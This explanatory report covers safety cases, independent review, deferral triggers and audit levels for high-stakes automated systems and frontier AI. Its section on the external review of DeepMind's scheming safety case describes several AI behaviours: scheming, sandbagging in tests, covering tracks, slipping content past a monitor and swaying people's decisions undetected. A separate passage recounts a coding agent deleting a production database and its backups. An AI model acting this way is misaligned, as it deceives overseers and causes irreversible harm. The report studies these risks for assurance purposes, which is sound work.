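# Independent Safety Review and Deferral Rules for Automated High-Stakes Decisions

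## Safety cases, automated decisions and the two places for outside judgment

Independent safety review is the examination of a system by a person or organisation that neither built it nor is buying it. British regulators have relied on it for decades in nuclear power, offshore oil and the railways. Since about 2024, researchers, governments and some AI companies have been trying to apply it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A related tool, the deferral rule, sets in advance when a decision passes from whoever would normally make it to someone else. It can hold back a whole product or send one doubtful decision to a person while the product keeps running.

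Both tools matter most when a developer wants to deploy a system and knows that the argument for its safety has gaps. This situation is common. Writing as an Australian offshore-safety official, Wilkinson (2002) thought in *Safety Cases* that few safety cases, if any, could count as complete.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The definition derives from a UK Ministry of Defence standard. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the developer sets objectives that define "safe enough", argues that the system meets them, supplies evidence for the argument, and states the scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds.

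Buhl and colleagues illustrate how the parts fit together with a sketch of a safety case for an AI model, though they do not vouch for its soundness. The objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm even if it tried. The evidence includes capability tests and a report from outside red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The scope allows for a year of expected improvement in the prompts and software around the model, and past that point the developer has to write a new case.

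Engineers usually draw the argument in a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims beneath it, and evidence at the bottom. Wherever lower items support a higher one, an argument explains why they are enough to establish it. People new to the method tend to leave these arguments out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects to an AI template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument to show why the evidence supports it. The international standard quoted in *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026) requires both that the conclusion follow if the premises are true and that the premises be true, so a reviewer can challenge a case on either point.

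The system is also assumed to be unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. Following a checklist of good practices is not enough, because a developer can follow every item and still build something dangerous.

### From nuclear plants to AI models

Feakins and colleagues date the formal start of the practice to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. It spread largely in response to accidents. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people, and two years later there was a chemical disaster at Seveso, Italy. From 1984 British regulations required manufacturers who handled dangerous substances to write safety reports on their own sites. In 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea, and 167 men died. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, reproduced in Thompson and Taylor's *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018),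 was that every operator should have to submit a safety case to the regulator for each of its installations. Regulations of 1992 put that and other main recommendations into force, according to *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), a study by HSE, the British workplace-safety regulator.

By 1998 the railways and the armed forces also required safety cases. *A methodology for safety case development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) describes an equivalent document, under another name, in the standard for aircraft software. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reports that safety cases were established in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and rail, but that interest in healthcare was still at an early stage and mainly concerned infusion pumps and health IT.

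The spread of safety cases reflected a change in how Britain regulated danger. Older rules prescribed solutions. A 1965 regulation, for instance, forbade anyone to use a power press after its tools were set until an appointed person had tested every safety device on it. Rules like that work while the machinery stays the same. The newer approach sets a goal and leaves whoever creates the risk to show how they meet it, with a regulator to challenge the answer. That flexibility suits a technology that changes every few months, and Buhl and colleagues make it one of their main arguments for using safety cases in AI.

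Whether safety cases prevent accidents is harder to establish. Wilkinson describes an oil platform whose operator, while writing its safety case, found long runs of pressure-relief pipe with no emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million on the repair. The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that 40% of the risks in the aircraft's safety case remained open or badly mitigated, including the fatal one. The case was approved anyway during a PowerPoint session, and hardly anyone at the base that flew the aircraft knew the document existed. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. Practitioners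 mostly agree, but Buhl and colleagues admit that the systematic evidence is thin.

AI companies are adopting the method even though those doubts remain unresolved. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written safety cases into their safety policies. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described them as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power when each new level of capability brings unplanned behaviour.

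### What makes an automated decision high-stakes

An automated decision is a choice that a computer system makes and carries out, or one that takes effect unless a person steps in. Most such decisions are harmless. A decision is high-stakes when it can cause severe harm, or when it can cause moderately serious harm that is hard to reverse or falls on people who did not choose the risk. A badly chosen advertisement is not high-stakes merely because nobody consented to it, since the harm is too minor.

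*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) sets its own threshold for "severe harm" because Google DeepMind's safety case did not define the term. The threshold is losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. That suits a frontier model, but in a hospital one death is severe enough. The paper also collects cases in which one accepted change did enormous damage. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. Nobody acted maliciously in either case, but the change had access to something important and ordinary controls let it through.

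Whether an action can be reversed depends partly on what else the system can reach. Companies can usually restore a deleted database from backups, but Stroud relays an April 2026 incident in which an AI coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in one command.

Flixborough remains a clear example of harm to people who did not choose the risk. Besides the dead and injured at the plant, who had at least taken jobs there, there were 53 recorded casualties outside it.

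Engineers use a related measure, criticality, to set how much rigour a system needs. The version car makers use combines the severity of the possible harm, people's exposure to it, and the chance of controlling it once things go wrong. It does not consider whether the people at risk have consented, which matters more for a patient or a pedestrian than for a driver who has bought the car.

### Releasing a system and letting it decide

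Two kinds of decisions can be high-stakes. People at a developer decide whether to train a system further, release it, or put it to a new use. Once running, the system makes its own decisions, perhaps thousands a day, about individual patients or payments. People have time to debate a release, but a single automated decision may take only milliseconds.

A safety case is written to support a decision about releasing a system. In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or regulator uses it to decide whether to go ahead. Outside judgment here takes the form of sign-off, an approval required before anyone may train the system further, release it or use it. Not every review requires approval. Under the 1984 rules for British chemical plants, the regulator could demand a better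 report but did not formally approve it, whereas an offshore operator needed the regulator's acceptance before it could lawfully start. Wilkinson explains that once the regulator had accepted the operator's description of how it would run the platform, departing from it was an offence. A release deferral postpones approval until a stated condition is met.

For frontier AI, "release" has to cover more than public access, because a model can do damage while it is still in training or while only staff are using it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. The company's September guidelines call for structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. Feakins and colleagues would go further. They complain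 that most AI safety cases amount to a claim that testers found nothing wrong at the end of development. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that test flights are only one step among many.

It must also be clear which decision a safety case supports. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used its safety case in deciding to deploy its Gemini 2.5 Pro model or had written it as a research exercise. When this is unclear, a reviewer can criticise the argument but can hardly approve a decision.

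Once the system is running, outside judgment enters through case deferral, in which one decision passes from the automated system to a person while the system carries on with the rest. The person might be a nurse or a bank clerk who has never seen the safety case and has no view on whether the product should exist. Deferral is set off by a trigger, a condition that someone or something can observe. Leaving the system alone to decide when to defer is risky. According to a post-mortem on the deleted database, which Stroud quotes, an agent's own confirmation of an irreversible action is worth little because it comes from the same system that had just judged the action to be a good idea.

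### A hospital that never tested on children

A hypothetical hospital system compares each medication order a doctor enters with the patient's record. It can then change the dose, substitute another drug or cancel a duplicate before the order reaches the pharmacy. The developer has tested the system at three hospitals on adults but not children. Its decisions are high-stakes on every count because a wrong dose can kill, an injection cannot be undone, and patients do not choose the hospital's software.

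The missing tests on children are a known gap, a weakness in the safety case that the developer or a reviewer has identified but nobody has resolved. Because the patient's date of birth identifies every order this gap affects, the hospital can adopt a simple rule that a clinician, rather than the system, handles any order for a patient under 18. The rule adds no evidence about how the software would treat a child, but the developer can now limit the safety case to adults so that its claim matches the evidence. Safety still depends on correct birth dates and on clinicians judging the orders well.

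If a fourth hospital wants the system but stocks different drugs and keeps its records differently, every order there comes from an untested setting, and none stands out as riskier than the rest. A trigger that detected this gap would defer every order, which is the same as not switching the system on. Whether the system is suitable for that hospital should therefore be settled as part of the decision to release it there.

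A hidden flaw in the model is worse, because nobody knows which orders it affects. Suppose the model learned in training to set the dose of a common blood thinner slightly too high for some patients. No rule sends these doses to a clinician, and a clinician who saw one would probably let it pass because it falls within the normal range.

Some arithmetic shows how little case deferral helps. Let the system handle *N* orders a week, and let the flaw spoil a share *f* of them. If the trigger catches a share *r* of the spoiled orders, and clinicians correct a share *c* of those it catches, the number of spoiled orders that still reach patients is

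*N* × *f* × (1 − *r* × *c*).

Suppose a system handles 10,000 orders a week, 600 of them for children, and 5 spoiled orders are spread evenly across all ages. The rule about children sends clinicians 6% of the spoiled orders, so even if they corrected every one they saw, an average of 4.7 of the 5 would get through. Also sending them a random tenth of the adult orders would reduce that only to about 4.2. For errors that come from the system's inexperience with children, by contrast, *r* is close to 1, so the number that get through depends almost entirely on how many the clinicians correct.

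Frontier developers face a harder version of the hidden flaw. DeepMind's safety case concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. A scheming model would deliberately make its outputs look ordinary. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked either the stealth or the awareness of its own situation that it would need to cause severe harm this way, citing tests of the model's abilities. The outside team countered that the failures at Knight Capital and CrowdStrike had caused severe harm without any stealth. This dispute is about the model as a whole, so a clerk reviewing one output could not settle it.

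A gap can move from one group to the other. If the hospital's pharmacists compared several months of orders, they might notice that bleeding was more common than it should be, even though no single order had looked wrong. That would be grounds for suspending the system. If they then traced the fault to patients with poor kidney function, the flaw would be visible in individual orders, and the hospital could write a trigger for it. Until then, protection depends entirely on the decision to release the system or keep it running, and on the quality of the review behind that decision.

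The hospital and its supplier have three questions to answer. When should the developer need an outsider's sign-off before the system goes live, rather than relying on its own judgment? How should they define the triggers, given that a computer can check "under 18" much more easily than "unusual patient"? And how far can they trust the reviewers, given that the Nimrod's safety case was also signed off?

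## What counts as a known gap in a safety case

A known gap remains one until someone resolves it. The developer could limit the hospital system's safety case to adults, for example. The missing tests on children would then be a limit on scope, because the developer would no longer make any claim about children. Alternatively, the developer could estimate how often the system would harm a child, and the gap would become a residual risk if the hospital's medical director accepted that figure in writing. The faulty dose of blood thinner, by contrast, is an undiscovered flaw until someone notices the bleeding, so even an honest developer could not list it before then.

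Developers can misuse these labels. Restricting the system to adults in the manual has no effect if doctors still enter children's orders, and a gap marked "accepted" still counts as a known gap if no one has estimated its size.

### How a doubt opens and closes a case

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) sets out unusually exact rules for handling doubts in Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases. Anyone examining a case can attach a doubt, called a defeater, to any claim, inference or piece of evidence. The affected claim immediately counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the claim that the system is safe. If an investigator refutes the doubt, the argument stands. If the doubt proves right, the developer has to change the argument or the system, or else accept the flaw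 as a residual risk, which the method allows only when the flaw is insignificant. The case is "open" until the doubt is resolved in one of these ways. In these terms, a known gap is any defeater that keeps a case open, even if no one has investigated it yet.

An unsupported claim may still be true. If a developer argues that a system is safe because it passed a test, and a reviewer finds a fault in the test, the reviewer has removed a reason to think the system is safe without giving any reason to think it is dangerous. The fault is still enough to delay approval, because the burden of proof is on the developer.

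Closing every known gap does not prove a system safe. In *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby requires an argument to have no undefeated defeaters, but offers this as a standard for good justification, not knowledge, because certainty about the truth would require omniscience.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, decide whether a flaw is small enough to accept by asking how likely the developer is to have misjudged it and what the worst result would be. If the combination exceeds a threshold for concern, the doubt is "significant" and the developer must remove or mitigate it. Smaller doubts can stay, but the developer has to watch their number. For example, automated checkers sometimes cannot tell whether software has a fault and leave the question to a person, who may get it wrong. Ten such questions might be tolerable when a hundred would not be.

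A safety case also needs to record dismissed doubts. The template in *Defeater Cards* (2026) has fields for the reason behind each defeater, the assumptions used in judging it, and its severity. A reviewer can then check why the developer dismissed a doubt and reopen it if an assumption no longer holds.

### Contradictions, bad inferences and unreliable evidence

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of defeater by what they attack. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to think a claim is false. If the hospital's supplier claims that its system never exceeds the maximum dose of a drug, one order above the maximum rebuts the claim. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is sound. For example, good performance at three hospitals does not show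 that the system will perform well at a fourth that stocks different drugs. An undermining defeater gives a reason to doubt the evidence itself. For example, the pharmacists who graded the system's doses may have seen its answers before making up their own minds.

The repair depends on the kind of defeater. A supplier facing a rebuttal has to fix the system or weaken the claim. New tests can replace undermined evidence, but repeating the old tests more carefully at the same three hospitals would not strengthen the inference about the fourth. Terminology varies. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the method's manifesto, has only two categories of defeater and classes evidence too weak for its claim as "undercutting".

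Developers are badly placed to find defeaters in their own work. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares a developer to a defence lawyer, whose job is to argue one side as strongly as possible. Barrett, Fox and colleagues want colleagues from outside the team, and then people from outside the organisation, to act as prosecutor. They cite an outside review of a missile-defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch. Checklists may also help. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies defeaters collected from published safety cases, but leaves user testing to later work.

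### The outside review of DeepMind's safety case

In April 2026 a team of six published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which applies Assurance 2.0 to DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. Each member worked about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Robin Bloomfield, one of the six, co-invented Assurance 2.0, while some of the others had never worked on safety cases before. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with the team. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, worked more closely with Anthropic when it reviewed that company's risk reports. The DeepMind reviewers could not tell whether the safety case had informed a deployment decision, but they held it to the standard required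 for such a decision.

DeepMind's argument has a simple logical form. Let *H* mean that the model causes severe harm, *S* that it has stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and *A* that it has basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and where it is running. Then:

*H* → (*S* and *A*)

not *S*, or not *A*

therefore, not *H*.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so a critic has to dispute one of them. The reviewers focused on the premise that severe harm requires stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary workplace oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe damage, and that a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers found no threat modelling or worked examples to support this reasoning, and called it an intuitive analogy.

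The reviewers compare it with the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures. Only the CrowdStrike failure meets their definition of severe harm, which takes its thresholds from a New York AI law and a British government risk scale. They put its cost at $2 billion or more in the UK alone, whereas Knight Capital lost less than half of the $1 billion required by the definition.

One good counter-example is still enough to rebut the claim that people under ordinary oversight "cannot" cause severe harm, but it weakens the claim about scheming less. CrowdStrike's engineers were not trying to crash millions of machines, and DeepMind could reply that a saboteur who was would usually have to hide the purpose of the change. It is harder to answer another of the reviewers' objections, that an employee might give the model excessive permissions or paste sensitive information into its instructions, and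 the model could then do severe damage with little stealth or awareness of its own.

DeepMind's evidence that Gemini lacked stealth or awareness came from tests. For each result, the reviewers asked how much more likely that result would be if the claim were true than if the claim were false. Evidence *E* strongly supports a claim *C* only when P(*E* | *C*) is much larger than P(*E* | not *C*). The reviewers gave verbal ratings rather than numerical ones because the tests overlapped and any probabilities would have been highly subjective.

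Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness checked much the same thing, whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. A model might fail such a test only because it uses software tools poorly. The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests gave real support. One required the model to cover its tracks, and the other to get forbidden content past an automated monitor. They concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini could not reliably do these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the stealth or awareness that would matter in use. DeepMind had mainly tested the language model by itself, but staff would use it with tools, stored memory and other software, which could supply information the model lacked or link harmless-looking steps into a harmful sequence.

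The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion. They did not try to show that Gemini would cause severe harm. The first counter-case concerns DeepMind's reliance on tests. A model that underperforms on purpose (known as sandbagging) could get the same low scores as an incapable one, and DeepMind had not ruled this out. The second concerns its reliance on human oversight. DeepMind had not specified who would review the model's work or who could stop the model, and in one of its own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being caught. The third is that DeepMind offered evidence about its model but none about itself, such as how it controls updates, protects its tests from tampering or resists commercial pressure to loosen oversight.

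DeepMind had already pointed out 10 of the 20 defeaters on the reviewers' list, including possible sandbagging and the small number of people whose scores it had used for comparison.

### Whether any frontier model could pass

DeepMind called its defeaters important but still expected its conclusion to hold in the near future. The reviewers inferred that DeepMind had accepted the defeaters as residual risks, and objected that it had neither measured those risks nor explained why they were acceptable. They added, as a general rule, that nobody can accept the residual risks of a safety case while it contains unmitigated defeaters.

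Read literally, this requirement is stricter than Assurance 2.0, which lets a developer accept an insignificant defeater. Most safety cases in any industry would also fail it, if Wilkinson was right that few are ever complete. In their advice to developers, the reviewers ask only for an estimate of the risk from each unresolved defeater and a justification for accepting it. This weaker requirement is easier to defend, and DeepMind's case doesn't meet it either.

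Frontier developers would struggle even with the milder rule, because the possible harm is so large. Take the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, a one-in-ten-million chance per year of a mass-casualty event. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model hid dangerous abilities during testing, and that a model which had done so would have a 1% chance per year of causing such an event. The risk from that one defeater is

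0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year,

or 1,000 times the limit. To accept the risk, the developer would have to defend far smaller numbers, and testing alone cannot supply them. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that it would take about 115,000 years of testing to establish the failure rate required of critical aircraft systems, one in a billion per hour. Aircraft makers avoid this because they understand their designs well enough to be confident, before testing begins, that few critical faults remain. Nobody understands a frontier model that well.

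Small doubts also add up. Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined a seven-component fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks, in which every component had to hold. If the components are independent and each is true with probability *p*, the fragment is true with probability *p*⁷. For the fragment to reach 95%, *p* must be 0.95^(1/7), or about 99.3%. A more cautious method adds the doubts together and gives almost the same answer, since 5% divided by seven is about 0.7%. With 90% confidence in each component, confidence in the fragment would be 48% by multiplication and 30% by adding doubts.

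The same team used a panel of simulated experts, all run on OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model, to assess eight defeaters to the cyber case. The panel rated seven of them 62–73% likely to hold, but a panel of chatbots is weak evidence. The calculation also has a problem. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that deleting part of an argument raises the calculated confidence, because there is less left to doubt. They put little weight on the absolute values and use them to find the weakest parts of a case.

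The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the public document describing the model, cited the safety case. That makes it less convincing for a developer in DeepMind's position to reply that it was publishing research, not asking permission to deploy. The developer could also object that the rule punishes candour, since a case that admitted no defeaters would look stronger. The reviewers worry that public criticism might discourage developers from publishing. But they found ten defeaters that DeepMind had not mentioned, so leaving defeaters out offers limited protection when reviewers do their own searching.

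A more promising reply is to make a narrower claim. A model that summarises documents for a few staff, with no internet access and no power to change anything, can do far less damage than one that edits Google's production code. A developer can reasonably accept more doubt when the use is less critical. The developer can also offer a second, independent argument. If two independent arguments each had a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that both were wrong would be 1 in 10,000. DeepMind's case had separate arguments for stealth and awareness, but sandbagging could undermine the evidence for both. A frontier model might therefore pass the milder rule for a narrow use. On present evidence, no developer could meet that rule by claiming that a model is incapable of severe harm wherever a company the size of Google might use it.

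### Whether safety cases suit AI at all

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) leaves open whether safety cases are the right approach for a technology that changes as fast as AI. Engineers designed safety cases for mature systems. They are less useful when risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model, and they cannot rule out a risk that nobody has thought of. A safety case could then create a false sense of safety, as the Nimrod's did.

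Speed is the easier problem to answer. A developer can give its safety case an expiry date and list the events that would reopen it, such as a new model version, wider access or a jump in test scores. DeepMind limited its case to immediate successors within four months. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had not tied this limit to anything measurable, even though it was working to improve planning and other useful abilities that would also help a model scheme. Feakins and colleagues are just as critical of current practice, but they would keep AI safety cases and rebuild them on the methods of older safety-critical industries.

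Unknown risks are more serious, and an expiry date does not address them. But no basis for a release decision other than a safety case can rule them out either, and a table of test scores also leaves readers to guess how the developer got from the scores to the conclusion. Because DeepMind published its reasoning, outsiders could find the premise about stealth and dispute it. That is a good reason to ask developers for safety cases, but an approved safety case does not prove that a system is safe.

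Reviewers will also have to work faster. DeepMind's case was meant to cover four months, but this team spent three months on a single round of criticism and published its findings about eleven months after DeepMind's paper.

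## What makes a review independent, and what sign-off adds

The six people who reviewed DeepMind's safety case could criticise its claims about Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they had no power to stop the company releasing the model. A reviewer can have independence without authority, and vice versa. A reviewer can also be independent of the developer in some respects but not others.

### Who chooses, pays, sets limits and publishes

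The supplier of the hospital prescribing system may advertise an "independent review" even though it chose and paid the reviewer, decided which records the reviewer saw and kept the right to approve the report. A hospital can ask about each of these separately, and most of the answers should be in the contract between the supplier and the reviewer.

A developer that chooses its own reviewer can pick a lenient one, or drop a strict one the next time. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues want standard contract terms to prevent this. Payment creates a similar problem. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, some of whom decline, and never makes payment depend on the results. Brundage and colleagues support keeping payment independent of results but consider this too weak on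 its own, because an auditor may still expect future work or access to depend on a favourable report.

Whoever sets the scope can keep a known gap out of the report without anyone lying. If the supplier asks for a review of adult orders only, every finding may be correct, but the missing tests on children will never come up. Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors choose their own measures and widen the inquiry as problems emerge. Control of access has a similar effect, since a reviewer has only the model versions, documents and staff that the developer makes available to work with. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to assume the worst, as financial auditors may.

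Outside testers of frontier models have given up more independence over publication than over anything else. The contract terms that OpenAI has made public require an assessor to get written approval before publishing. The company says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause lists no grounds for refusal. The contract also makes its own terms confidential. METR and another testing organisation, Apollo Research, have published reports after this process, so approval can be obtained, but the developer still decides whether to give it.

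A reviewer should not have helped to build what it reviews. A firm that designed the supplier's tests would be judging its own work. Owning shares in the company under review raises a related concern, and Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding them directly. They would let other members of an audit team keep their shares if they disclosed them, because so many experts on frontier AI own such shares that a total ban might leave too few auditors.

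That compromise is typical because the people who understand a frontier model best have often worked for its developer, and the deepest access usually comes with a confidentiality agreement. A reviewer who was independent in every respect might know very little about the system.

### How much separation IEC 61508 demands

Older industries have rules for how far a reviewer should stand from the work. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a reactor when the pressure climbs too high. It requires a functional safety assessment, in which people who did not do the work judge whether the system is safe enough. The required distance depends on how much harm a failure could cause and on the safety integrity level, a grade from 1 to 4 for how reliable the safety system has to be. The text that IEC (1997) prepared shortly before the first edition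 sets these minimums:

| Typical consequence of failure | Integrity level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | 1 | Independent person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | 2 | Independent person or department |
| Several deaths | 3 | Independent department or organisation |
| Very many deaths | 4 | Independent organisation |

The integrity scale applies to designing and building the safety system itself, and the consequence scale applies to most of the rest of its life. A system that could kill several people does not automatically need level 3. Where the table gives a choice, a new or complex design, unfamiliar technology and a lack of standard parts are reasons to choose the more independent option. Anyone who chooses less independence than the table recommends should explain why in writing.

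Later sources confirm the scheme. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003), a US government guide, adapts the same pattern from the 1998 edition for levels 1 to 3. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, a supplier's guide, describes it for all four levels in the 2010 edition.

Under the table, the hospital system would need review by at least an independent department, since a wrong dose can kill a patient and the technology is new. If one hidden flaw could kill several patients, the system would need review by an independent organisation. A frontier model that could cause mass casualties belongs in the bottom row. These are only analogies, however. Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Functional Safety* that the 2010 edition does not permit AI in safety systems, partly because nobody can fully specify or check what a trained model will do.

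The word "organisation" is also used loosely. A company's own safety unit can qualify if its management and resources are separate from those of the development team. Sammarco and Fries even count a separate division of the same company as a "third party". Brundage and colleagues reject this for frontier AI and say that an internal audit team cannot provide credible assurance on its own. They disagree because a review can be meant to find faults or to reassure the public. An engineer from another division may be very good at finding faults, but the public has little reason to believe a company's report on itself.

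In some respects, the engineering standard requires more for assessors than AI reviewers usually get. IEC requires that assessors have access to everyone involved and to all relevant information and equipment. Assessors and the managers responsible for safety must both approve the assessment plan, so the developer cannot set the scope alone. The assessment must take place before the hazard exists. The requirements for assessors do not cover who pays them or whether they may publish.

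### What each AI Assurance Level offers

For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade the audit rather than the auditor. The levels describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion and how much the auditor has to take on trust. A high level does not mean that a company is safe, since an auditor could be very confident that the company's safeguards are poor.

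| Level | Duration | Access | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents and key staff | Obvious dangerous abilities; glaring gaps in documentation | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the inner workings of key systems; safety cases, incident records and staff across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff ignore | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
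| AAL-3, high | Several years | The full workings of every model; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

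They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, such as companies that had produced a system within three months of the state of the art in the past year. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, though heavy investment might make both possible during 2027. Their cost estimates, which they call highly uncertain, are $300,000–$600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

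The main reason to go beyond AAL-1 is that an accurate audit of one product can give a wrong picture of the company. A developer also has unreleased models, special versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than anything it sells. An audit of the public chatbot may miss the system that could do the most damage. A small change, such as relaxing a filter or connecting the model to a new tool, can also make the findings out of date. At AAL-2, the auditor looks at several systems and how the company makes decisions, and checks that the audited model is the one people are using.

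Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. The review of DeepMind's safety case lasted long enough to qualify, but it would probably fall short on access because the team had so little contact with the company.

The levels also require more independence as audits go deeper. Auditors disclose conflicts of interest at AAL-1, observe cooling-off periods between jobs at AAL-2, and take no money from the audited company at AAL-3. This is sensible in principle but hard to carry out. For example, AAL-2 calls for accredited auditors, but the same paper lists an accreditation programme among the things the field still has to set up.

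### Testing a model and checking a company

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts outside assessments by purpose. In *confirmation*, the assessor checks the developer's own work. The assessor may rerun tests, examine whether they measure the right thing, or follow the reasoning from the results to the safety conclusion. In *robustness* work, the assessor applies different methods, including attacks on the model's safeguards. In *supplementation*, the assessor provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

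The Forum does not spell out how the categories relate to independence. An assessor doing supplementation helps produce the developer's evidence, so should not later confirm it. Robustness work gives an assessor the most freedom to choose methods. Confirmation starts from the developer's choices, but it may be the only practical option when the original work was very expensive.

OpenAI's review of gpt-oss is one such case. Before releasing the model, which anyone can download and modify, the company retrained it to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods over several weeks. The reviewers improved the work, but OpenAI decided which of their recommendations to adopt, and it published its reasons for rejecting some.

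All these assessments concern a model or the argument about it. A compliance review instead checks whether a company does what it has promised. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) deals with the promises in a company's safety framework, its published policy for managing severe risks. Judging whether the framework is good enough is a separate task, which the paper calls an adequacy review.

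They illustrate the method with a promise to keep a safety case accurate after release. The reviewer breaks the promise down into controls that are easy to check, such as whether the company has named two people to monitor the safety case, reviews its list of threats every quarter, and holds a meeting about the safety case after each release. A company could pass every check with a safety case that was wrong from the start, or fail most of them and have a harmless model.

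A compliance review is therefore only as demanding as the company's promises. Homewood and colleagues point to an Anthropic policy under which the company "may" ask outside experts for input before a final decision, which the company could not breach whether it asked them or not. They suggest replacing such clauses with commitments that take effect under stated conditions, which a reviewer could check.

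They also describe three levels of thoroughness that a review could have. In the minimal version, one of the Big Four accounting firms reads high-level material such as organisation charts and board minutes, on no fixed schedule, and the company announces only that a review took place. In the comprehensive version, accountants and specialists carry out a review every 12 months, examining technical systems as well as paperwork and testing a detailed list of controls. The company publishes a summary and gives the full results to selected outsiders. The intermediate version pairs the accountants with an AI evaluation firm, because accountants know how to check compliance but know little about frontier AI, while the reverse is true of evaluators.

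The versions also differ in what happens when the company does not comply. Under the minimal version, the company does not have to delay anything. Under the other two, it must delay certain actions until it complies in key areas. Even the comprehensive version does not require the strictest option that Homewood and colleagues consider, which is to wait for compliance in every area.

### The power to test, advise, publish or block

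A reviewer may hold any of four powers. The power to test lets it examine the system itself. The power to give an opinion means the developer has to receive its judgment, but not follow it. The power to publish lets it make its judgment public without the developer's permission. The power to block, which is the only one of the four that counts as sign-off, means the developer may not go ahead without the reviewer's approval.

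An IEC 61508 assessor gives an opinion that can easily be mistaken for sign-off. At the end of the assessment, the assessor recommends acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. Lundteigen notes that the related standard for process plants makes an assessment mandatory before start-up, but the assessor's conclusion is still a recommendation. The power to block has to come from a law, a contract or a company rule.

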